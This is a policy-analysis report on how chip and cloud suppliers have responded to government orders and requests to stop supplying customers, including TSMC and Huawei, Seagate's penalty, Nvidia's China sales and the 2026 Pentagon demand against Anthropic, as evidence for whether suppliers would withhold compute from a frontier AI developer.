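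The study counts customers but does not measure how much each one buys, so this finding does not show that the resale fraction is low. Existing customers could have bought more, as Nvidia's probably would during a shortage, though the fall in revenue shows that they did not make up the whole gap here. If the lost customers had provided 9% of a supplier's revenue, a net fall of 8.6% would mean that the supplier had replaced almost none of their business. If they had provided 17%, it would have replaced about half. Crosignani and colleagues do not report that percentage, so the resale fraction cannot be calculated from their results, even for these suppliers.

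Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, found little sign that American firms shifted their sales to other markets after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Losing one market apparently weakened their sales elsewhere. Unlike Nvidia, these firms probably had no waiting list of customers.

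Banks cut term lending to suppliers of listed Chinese companies by an estimated 47%, though the plausible range is about 13% to 67%. They also charged more and lent for shorter periods. Existing credit lines did not shrink significantly, so these suppliers could still draw on money banks had already promised. A cloud provider building data centres also needs large new loans, so it would be more exposed to such a change than most of the companies in the study.

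### Dropping more customers than the law required

American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on the lists, ending 50% to 75% more of these relationships than comparable firms did. The baseline rate was low, so the increase may amount to only one extra lost customer per supplier every three to five years. The suppliers also took on fewer new Chinese customers. The paper's text reports a drop of 60% to 68%, but its coefficients imply about 40%.

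Nobody had ordered the suppliers to drop these customers, so this is the study's closest example of voluntary withholding. But a supplier can be liable if an unlisted customer passes its products to a listed one, and Crosignani and colleagues suggest that fear of this liability, or of future listings, explains much of the caution. A cloud provider might similarly turn away a developer's affiliates, or other companies that could resell computing power to the developer, if an order made the provider responsible for where the computing power ended up. A request alone would give it much less reason to do so.

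Even this extra caution is weak evidence of how a supplier would treat its largest customer. On average, Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers by number. A supplier can more easily give up a few smaller buyers to avoid legal risk than one that provides a fifth of its revenue.

### Who took the sales

The listed Chinese companies replaced many of their American suppliers. They formed roughly 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable companies did, and their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Revenue also rose by about 14% to 17% at companies in allied countries that already supplied the listed companies. American firms therefore lost business under the policy, and part of it went to foreign competitors.

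Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found a similar pattern in monthly trade data. American controls on the semiconductor industry reduced US chip exports, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union and Japan increased. The earlier example of two suppliers would predict this when an order binds only one of them.

A frontier developer cut off by American suppliers might have trouble finding a replacement abroad, because in late 2026 few foreign companies could offer enough advanced computing power at short notice. It could more easily turn to another American supplier that the order did not cover.

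## Case histories: governments ordering suppliers to stop

In 2020, the United States ordered TSMC to stop supplying one of its largest customers, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Averages across many suppliers show little about how such an order affects a single company.

### TSMC and Huawei

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, a list of restricted foreign companies. TSMC, which makes its chips in Taiwan, judged that they contained too little American technology for the law to apply, so it kept supplying Huawei.

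TSMC does not name its large customers, but its 2020 annual report shows that "Customer B", almost certainly Huawei, provided 14% of revenue in 2019 and 12% in 2020. Huawei Central's *TSMC's 5nm process out of stock for Kirin 9000*, from a site for Huawei enthusiasts, ranks Huawei as TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple. In 2018, TSMC's second-largest customer accounted for less than 10% of revenue. Huawei's share therefore grew in 2019, the same year that the US government publicly called it a security risk, and TSMC kept all the business that the law still allowed.

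In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software, and tightened the rule again in August. TSMC said it took no new orders from Huawei after the May announcement. The rule gave manufacturers 120 days to deliver chips already in production, and TSMC ended its shipments when that period ran out in mid-September.

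Huawei bought heavily before the deadline. Customer B paid TSMC NT$167.4 billion (about $5.7 billion) in 2020, more than in 2019, even though TSMC shipped to it for only eight and a half months. Its average monthly spending rose by about 55%. Newer, more expensive chips may explain some of the increase, but Huawei had an obvious reason to stockpile. It provided about 17% of TSMC's revenue in the first nine months of 2020, so the full-year figure of 12% understates how much TSMC depended on it just before the cut-off.

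TSMC's revenue still rose by 25.2% in 2020. Monthly figures from TSMC (2020) make it possible to look at the period after the cut-off separately:

| NT$ billion per month | January to September 2020 | October to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer B | 18.6 | 0 |
| All other customers | 90.0 | 120.5 |
| Total | 108.6 | 120.5 |

(The table assumes that Customer B was Huawei and bought nothing after September.)

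Other customers increased their spending by NT$30.5 billion a month, more than Huawei had been paying. Not all of this came from reselling Huawei's capacity, because Apple's new phones would have raised TSMC's sales that autumn anyway. Growth also slowed, with November revenue up only 15.7% from a year earlier, compared with 26.4% for the first eleven months. TSMC might have earned more with Huawei as a customer, if it had had the factory space. But the loss was small enough for TSMC to report that its results "have not been materially affected".

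The 120 days' notice let TSMC finish and sell the chips it had already started, and let Huawei build up stocks. A government could not give a supplier that much notice if it wanted to stop a training run that would finish in three months.

A supplier that obeys one government's order may still face claims in another country. In January 2021 China adopted a rule that lets Chinese companies seek damages from multinationals that harm them by obeying certain foreign laws, and TSMC warned investors that it could face significant legal liability.

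There is little sign that TSMC resisted the order. On the day the Commerce Department announced the May rule, TSMC announced plans for a factory in Arizona, which the US government had wanted. TSMC may have hoped for an exemption in return, but it did not get one.

The restrictions on supplying Huawei were later evaded, possibly without TSMC's knowledge. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. A chip manufacturer knows a chip's design and which company ordered it, but may not know who will end up using it.

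### Seagate and Huawei

Huawei also needed hard disk drives, and only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba could make them. The August 2020 rule covered drives from foreign factories that used certain equipment based on American technology. Seagate's two rivals promptly stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate continued for another 13 months and shipped 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*. (BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.)

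Seagate did not depend heavily on Huawei beforehand. It sold Huawei less than $400 million of drives in 2019 and more than $600 million in 2020. Those sales would be about 3% and 5% of Seagate's annual revenue at its rate in the second half of 2021, when it took in $6.2 billion. The true shares were probably slightly higher because Seagate's revenue was lower in 2019 and 2020.

Seagate stood to gain more from its rivals' departure than it had ever earned from Huawei. As in the earlier example of two suppliers, the one that kept serving the customer took over the others' business. In December 2020, when Huawei had no other source of drives, Seagate signed a three-year agreement that made it Huawei's "strategic supplier".

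When Huawei ordered two million drives in January 2021, a senior Seagate manager wrote "this is great!!!" in an internal message quoted by BIS. That month Seagate approved an extra $280 million of credit for Huawei on the day of the request, and in March it approved another $350 million within minutes. It had already reduced a US customer's allocation to send more drives to China. Huawei could still put pressure on Seagate, its only supplier. When it threatened to cancel its March orders unless deliveries increased, Seagate's staff discussed sending it drives meant for other customers.

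Seagate's finance chief said publicly in September 2020 that the company did not think it needed a licence. BIS found that Seagate had misread the rule by considering only the last stage of manufacturing instead of the whole process. Seagate had reasons to check its reading, because both competitors had reached the opposite conclusion and, in January 2021, one of its equipment suppliers warned that the rule could apply to drives made with the supplier's machines. Export Compliance Daily reported that Seagate still maintained in October 2022, after BIS had accused it of violations, that the law did not cover its drives.

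In April 2023 Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS (2023) described as the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. BIS also required audits and imposed a suspended five-year export ban, which it could activate if Seagate broke the terms.

BIS said the $300 million penalty was more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit from the sales, so the profit was less than $150 million. If the profit was $140 million, a company would have expected to gain from breaking the rule if it put its chance of being fined below 47%. At $100 million, the threshold would have been 33%. Seagate could also pay in quarterly instalments until July 2028, which reduced the penalty's value at the time of the settlement to about $230 million at a 10% annual discount rate. A penalty of this size would deter a supplier only if it thought it was fairly likely to be caught.

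Seagate's revenue hardly changed when it finally stopped shipping to Huawei. It was $3.115 billion in the quarter that ended just after the last shipments, and $3.116 billion in the next one. Demand for drives was strong at the time. Seagate replaced Huawei's business easily in late 2021, and might have been able to do so a year earlier, when it was already short of drives for other customers.

### Nvidia and China

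The American controls on Nvidia's sales to China initially restricted chips by performance rather than by customer. Nvidia could still sell slower chips, and for nearly three years it designed new ones to stay within the limit.

| Date | US government's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Required licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China | Nvidia designed the slower A800 and H800 for Chinese customers |
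| October 2023 | Extended the controls to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Chinese customers bought very few |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the faster H200 | Nvidia had earned nothing from the licences by April 2026 |
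| November 2026 | Required licences for more countries, to stop Chinese companies from renting chips there | Nvidia's forecast already assumed no data-centre computing sales to China |

China and a few smaller markets under the same controls provided between a fifth and a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before October 2023. In the quarter to April 2025, China still bought $4.6 billion of chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H20. Those sales were about 10% of Nvidia's total revenue, but a year later Nvidia shipped no Hopper chips to China.

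Nvidia's total revenue grew by 85% over that year, or by 107% excluding the earlier quarter's Hopper sales to China. In the quarter to October 2026, revenue was 103% higher than a year before. The controls did not cause this growth, which came mainly from AI customers outside China, but those customers could use the factory capacity that Nvidia no longer needed for China.

That did not help with H20s that Nvidia had already made or ordered parts for. It had designed them for China, and customers elsewhere could buy better chips. The $4.5 billion charge covered this stock and related purchase obligations and was almost as large as the quarter's Hopper sales to China. TSMC had 120 days to finish and sell Huawei's chips, but Nvidia had no notice. Broadcom could face a similar loss on finished chips for OpenAI.

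Most of the sales did not return when the US government reopened the market. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Kress said that sizeable orders "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025)). Other suppliers may also find that a suspended customer does not come back. The parallel is imperfect because the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chips, which an American developer's government would presumably not do after lifting its own order.

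The H200 licences have a similar history. BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that U.S. records list them as "Approved, not shipped". In spring 2026, Nvidia did not know whether China would let any H200s in.

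Nvidia lobbied throughout. In January 2025 it publicly attacked a Biden administration plan to limit chip exports worldwide, which the Trump administration dropped that May. Huang called the controls on China a failure and met President Trump shortly before the government reversed its H20 decision in July. Officials may have changed the policy for other reasons, such as the argument that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Its three sources described pressure inside the department, but this alone does not show that Nvidia asked for it.

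Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so short-term losses alone are unlikely to explain the lobbying. Looking further ahead, Huang said in May 2025 that China's AI chip market could be worth $50 billion within a few years, and he worried that Chinese developers would build their software around a rival's chips. A supplier with a long waiting list may therefore still lobby to keep a customer it could easily replace this year.

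The November 2026 rule would require licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, so that Chinese companies could not use the chips remotely through data centres there, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent then said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)).

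### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips, and US investigators suspect it helped restricted chips reach China. Press reports in 2025 put its purchases at about $2 billion, which would be only 1% or 2% of Nvidia's yearly revenue at the time.

The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and, in May 2025, asked Nvidia for records of its sales. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

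None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offence but were still investigating. Even if investigators prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, they will need separate evidence that Nvidia knew.

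YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) alleges that investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler after the company's lawyer called him. The Commerce Department has not said who gave that instruction, and the timing does not prove that the call prompted it. House Democrats have asked for records.

*With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe* (Estrada, 2026) links Huang's resignation on 12 November to reports of an affair with a Megaspeed executive. The White House said that Trump had been "totally involved" in Huang's reinstatement.

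Nvidia apparently stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the request for records, and there is no public evidence that the government had ordered it to. But Megaspeed was a small customer, and Nvidia risked penalties if it kept selling to a company it had reason to suspect. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a similar request about OpenAI.

### Obeying an order and resisting its adoption

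The table puts the cases side by side. The shares are approximate for Seagate and Megaspeed.

| Supplier and customer | Customer's share of revenue beforehand | When the supplier stopped | Financial result | Resistance or evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Huawei | 14% in 2019 | Four months after the May 2020 rule | Revenue rose 25% in 2020 | Sophgo's chips may have reached Huawei |
| Seagate, Huawei | 3% in 2019 | 13 months after the August 2020 rule | $300 million penalty; revenue flat in the next quarter | Seagate read the rule too narrowly |
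| Nvidia, China (H20) | 10% in the quarter to April 2025 | Immediately | $4.5 billion charge; revenue rose 85% in a year | Nvidia redesigned chips and lobbied |
| Nvidia, Megaspeed | 1% to 2% | Within weeks of a request for records | No visible effect | Suspected diversion, with no charges reported by 11 November 2026 |

The customer's share of revenue does not predict which supplier obeyed. TSMC gave up the largest customer in these cases and met its deadline, while Seagate broke the rule for a customer that had bought about 3% of its output. The clarity of the rule and the chance of taking over rivals' sales seem to have mattered more. TSMC also had a strong reason to obey because it could not run its factories without American equipment.

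Most other suppliers obeyed the August 2020 rule too. Micron and STMicroelectronics stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Broadcom told investors that the rule required it to suspend sales unless it got licences, and SK Hynix applied for one. Several of these companies now supply parts for AI chips, and their response to the Huawei rule is some reason to expect them to obey a similar order to stop supplying an AI developer.

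A supplier's dependence on a customer matters more before a government issues an order, or when the supplier is trying to get one changed, than when it is deciding whether to obey. Breaking an order brings penalties, whereas lobbying against it is legal and cheap. If Nvidia would lose $77 billion by refusing to supply the AI labs it supports financially, as estimated earlier, each percentage point it could cut from the probability of such an order would be worth $770 million. Six points would be worth more than all reported federal lobbying spending in 2024, about $4.4 billion.

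Money does not translate exactly into influence, and Nvidia failed to prevent several of the rules on China. But delaying a rule is often enough for a supplier. Huawei kept receiving TSMC's chips for sixteen months after the US government first added it to its Entity List, and Chinese companies could buy the A800 or H800 for about a year before the second round of controls. A frontier developer could finish a training run in much less time than either period.

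The design of an order affects how easily suppliers can work around it. Nvidia could meet a performance limit by selling a slightly slower chip, but TSMC could not get around a ban on supplying Huawei by changing the chip. Like the Huawei ban, an order to cut off one AI developer would name the customer. It would need to cover affiliates and resellers, since the Sophgo and Megaspeed cases both raise the possibility that a company can get chips through someone else.

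### When the customer is at home

Nvidia's Chinese customers and Huawei were foreign, and the US government wanted them to have less computing power. It might not want the same for OpenAI or Anthropic. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI developers, including both. A government that uses a developer's models may hesitate to order a cut-off that would interrupt its own work, or may exempt the services it uses and leave much of the developer's computing power running.

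A domestic developer also has more ways to fight an order. It employs voters, can lobby alongside its suppliers, and could ask a judge to block an order within days. Huawei could do little of this effectively in Washington. American export law largely exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary court review, but it gives the department no general power over sales between American companies. To stop those sales, the government would have to use a different law or pass a new one, which would give suppliers and developers time to oppose it.

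The financial results are also less reassuring about an order to stop supplying domestic buyers. Nvidia lost its Chinese sales while American cloud companies and AI labs were buying everything it could make. An order against several of those labs would take away some of the customers that had made up for the lost Chinese sales. TSMC and Seagate were also selling into strong markets when they lost Huawei as a customer, so none of these cases shows what happens in a slump.

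The government's close ties to Nvidia might help officials get a quick answer to a request, but they could also make the government reluctant to give an order that would hurt the company. The government has tried to take a share of Nvidia's sales to China, first through the 15% agreement and then through a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the United States for inspection. The president has also taken part in bringing back Nvidia's chief executive.

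In other respects a domestic order would be easier to enforce. The developer's chips sit in a limited number of very large data centres, mostly run by companies that American regulators can inspect. Nobody could hide a gigawatt of processors in Texas, though smugglers can move a few thousand through Singapore. No foreign government would threaten the supplier with damages for obeying. A developer also could not stockpile rented computing power the way Huawei stockpiled chips.

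Before the cut-off, Huawei accounted for 14% to 17% of TSMC's revenue. That is similar to the upper estimates of OpenAI's share of Nvidia's revenue and somewhat above OpenAI's 11% share of Microsoft's. TSMC's experience is therefore a useful precedent for suppliers like Nvidia and Microsoft, at least while demand is strong. It is a poor precedent for Oracle, which may come to rely on OpenAI for nearly half its revenue and has borrowed heavily to serve it. If the government ordered Oracle to switch off the machines, it might then have to decide whether to rescue the company.

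## Case histories: suppliers asked to stop without a binding order

In February 2026 the US Defense Department told every company that does business with the military to stop dealing with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a demand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military, kept working with Anthropic.

This is the closest anyone has come to asking suppliers to cut off a frontier developer without a binding order. But it is an awkward precedent, because the department wanted to punish Anthropic for restricting military use of its AI, not to stop a dangerous project.

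### What the department demanded

US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to permit two, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions.

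Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted on X that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred Amazon and Google from renting computing power to Anthropic and from selling its models. Hegseth allowed his department up to six months to move to another product but gave the companies no transition period.

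The department's formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March and were much narrower. They relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits.

| Measure | What it asked of companies dealing with Anthropic | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | End all business with Anthropic | A California court struck it down in August |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | Keep Anthropic's products out of national security systems | The same court struck it down; an appeal over its earlier injunction was still open in October |
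| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Stop using Claude on defence contracts | A Washington appeals court upheld it in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The government's lawyers asked the judge, Rita Lin, to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote in the post, since he had no authority to order it. But at a hearing in March they would not agree to an injunction against that part of the post, and said the department would "take action as needed". They told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

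Lin thought companies still had reason to worry. The department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the post by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. The expected penalty P in the decision rule was therefore above zero even though the demand had no legal basis. A cloud provider that earned $500 million a year from the military, and saw a 10% chance of losing that revenue for three years, would face an expected penalty of $150 million.

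### What the suppliers did

Microsoft responded first, on Thursday 5 March. Its lawyers had studied the designation and decided that the company could "continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects" (Fortune, 2026). Google and Amazon took the same position the next day, according to Heise's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position*.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all said they would keep selling Claude to customers outside the Defense Department, despite the defence secretary's order. Microsoft said Claude would stay available in its office software, GitHub and AI Foundry. Google and Amazon kept it on their cloud platforms, including Amazon's GovCloud for government customers. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that these assurances came from spokespeople speaking to CNBC, and that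 none of the companies issued a public statement.

The statements were mainly about selling Claude, but the companies also kept supplying Anthropic with computing power. Anthropic signed its large contract with Google in March. Amazon and Google both invested more in Anthropic in April, after Lin had temporarily blocked the post, so these investments carried less risk than they would have a month earlier.

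There is less evidence about Nvidia. It was not one of the three companies in these press reports, and it could have cut off little directly, since Anthropic mostly rents Nvidia's chips from cloud companies. But it had agreed to invest in Anthropic, and an investment would surely count as commercial activity.

### Money or law

A cloud provider forced to choose between Anthropic and the Defense Department might well have preferred Anthropic for commercial reasons. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year from May 2026. The department's main cloud contract, awarded in December 2022 to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, is worth at most $9 billion over about five and a half years, or around $400 million a year for each company if split evenly. The four companies also have other military business, and Microsoft sells the department a great deal of office software.

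Amazon and Google also owned large stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic listed both companies as affiliates in its disclosure to the court, which is reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

But doubts about legality would explain the same behaviour. A company whose lawyers have concluded that an order has no legal force could ignore it even without $11 billion a year at stake. All three companies also obeyed the part of the demand that did seem to have legal force, by excluding work for the Defense Department. If money had been their only concern, they might have fought for that work too, though it was probably too small to be worth it.

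Comparing the three suppliers doesn't settle whether they kept Anthropic because they depended on its revenue. Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 21% of Google Cloud's revenue but only 2% of Microsoft's, yet Microsoft made the same choice and announced it first. This counts slightly against dependence, but Microsoft had other reasons to keep Anthropic, including its investment in the company and the Claude features in its products.

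More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it, worried about the government's actions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations for government contractors told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. But Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single provider of language models.

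These buyers could replace Claude fairly cheaply, and many of them earn much of their income from the government, so Emerson's theory of dependence predicts that they would give way sooner than Amazon or Google. But the narrower legal restrictions also applied most clearly to these companies, so the legal explanation fits their behaviour just as well.

Suppliers may also have wanted to protect themselves. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment, without any findings or process. If a cloud company helped enforce an unlawful demand against one American customer, the government could more easily make another such demand, perhaps against the cloud company itself.

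### How the courts ruled

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that, as of September 2026, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received such a designation, so the courts had little precedent to go on. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth's post, and it took effect a week later.

It was unclear at first how much the injunction helped. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought it did not cover the second designation, though he could also see a reading on which it did. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to secure AI technology during an active conflict.

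In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no notice or chance to respond. She called the ban on all commercial activity, which the government no longer defended, a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with a target. She also found that the procurement law was meant to address covert sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic had merely argued openly about contract terms.

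A month later the Washington court reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation, by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for the department to fear that an overly restricted model might fail during a military operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

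For now, contractors may not use Claude on defence contracts, but suppliers may otherwise deal with Anthropic as they like. Some contractors may still do more than required. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. American suppliers were similarly cautious when they dropped Chinese customers that were not on the export control lists.

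The rulings are relevant to a future request to withhold computing power from a dangerous project. Lin objected to the government's motive, its haste and its lack of statutory authority. A government that had evidence of danger, gave the developer a hearing and relied on a suitable law would avoid all three objections, and the Washington ruling suggests that some judges would defer to it on national security. But a government in a hurry might skip the hearing. The developer could then get an injunction within about three weeks, and a cloud provider that wanted to keep its customer could wait for the judge to rule.

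### Cloud providers that did cut off a customer

Providers have sometimes acted quickly without an order. In late November 2010, the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon why it was hosting WikiLeaks, which had just begun to publish secret American diplomatic cables. Amazon removed the site within about a day. It denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken Amazon's terms by publishing material WikiLeaks did not own. Lieberman had no power to order the removal, and WikiLeaks's payments were trivial for Amazon.

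Amazon also cut off Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Since November it had sent Parler 98 examples of violent posts. After the attack, some Amazon employees called on the company to act, and Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores. On 9 January Amazon gave Parler little more than a day's notice and suspended the service the following night.

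Parler reportedly paid Amazon about $300,000 a month, or $3.6 million a year, which was less than 0.01% of the cloud division's 2020 revenue of $45.4 billion. Parler sued, but on 21 January 2021 a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. Parler was offline for five weeks before it returned with another host, even though its needs were tiny compared with a frontier developer's.

Microsoft moved more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, ordered an outside review. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft employees had been protesting against the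 company's work for the Israeli military for more than a year, and had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, in August.

The unit's own spending is not public, but the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had a three-year, $133 million contract with the whole Israeli defence ministry. That is about $44 million a year, less than 0.02% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft gave up only part of that, because it disabled particular services and kept its other contracts with the ministry. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article, so the cut-off came too late to stop the project.

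The table compares these cases with Anthropic's and with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. Each share is of the supplier's total revenue, except Parler's, which is of Amazon's cloud revenue. Anthropic's shares are based on its average minimum payments under the contracts in force by late 2026, so they were probably lower in March.

| Supplier and customer | Pressure | Customer's share of revenue | Time until the supplier acted |
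|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, WikiLeaks | Inquiry from a senator's staff | Negligible | About a day |
| Amazon, Parler | Public anger, employees, other companies' decisions | Less than 0.01% | Five days after the attack |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Press reports, employee protests | Less than 0.02% | Seven weeks after the report |
| Nvidia, Megaspeed | Government request for sales records | 1% to 2% | Within weeks |
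| Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic | Defence secretary's post | 1.5% to 4% | Limited only defence work |

In each of the three cloud cut-offs, the provider said the customer had broken its terms, so it had a contractual reason to suspend service. Nobody suggested that Anthropic had broken its contracts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If one of them had cut off Anthropic because of Hegseth's post, it would have risked a claim for damages.

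### Calls to slow down frontier AI

In 2026, many people in the industry asked governments to slow AI development but said little about suppliers in their proposals. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter makes no request of suppliers, though such tools might well involve chips or data centres.

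Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These duties would apply to developers. The government might need a cloud provider's help to block a training run, but the provider would then be helping to carry out a binding order.

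The waiting period would cost suppliers little. A developer could use its machines to serve users or run other research in the meantime, and most of its long contracts would require it to pay anyway. Even if OpenAI paid Microsoft nothing for 90 days, Microsoft would lose about $10 billion, or roughly 3% of its annual revenue. Suppliers therefore have less reason to fight this proposal than a permanent limit on computing power, which would reduce the orders they are now borrowing and building to fill.

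No chip or cloud company appears to have publicly promised to withhold computing power from a developer at the request of a government or safety body, or to have formally refused to do so. Suppliers' promises concern their own AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the memory maker Samsung were among the companies that agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set. That promise does not stop them from renting machines or selling memory to a customer building such a model.

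Two people who supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September, do have ties to Anthropic's suppliers. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, whose parent company rents computing power to Anthropic, but he does not run Google's cloud business. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also supplies Anthropic. From 2027 it can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so Musk could then withhold computing power without breaking a contract. But he also competes with Anthropic, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether he was acting out of concern for safety.

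In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He is therefore unlikely to stop supplying chips voluntarily, though he could disagree with Amodei about the risks and still grant a government's request. The US government may not make such a request soon, since David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture".

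### Few cases and many differences

These five cases are too few to show that suppliers cut off small customers and protect large ones. The suppliers dropped WikiLeaks, Parler, Unit 8200 and Megaspeed, and kept Anthropic. If size had no effect and exactly one customer was kept, there would still be a one-in-five chance that it was the largest. Counting Amazon, Google and Microsoft's refusals to drop Anthropic as three cases would make the pattern look much stronger than it is, because all three companies were responding to the same demand and their lawyers were reading the same laws.

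Anthropic accounts for about the same share of Amazon's total revenue as Megaspeed did of Nvidia's. Amazon kept Anthropic and Nvidia dropped Megaspeed, which suggests that something other than revenue share explains the different decisions. Nvidia risked penalties for helping to divert restricted chips, while Amazon had good reason to think it was acting legally.

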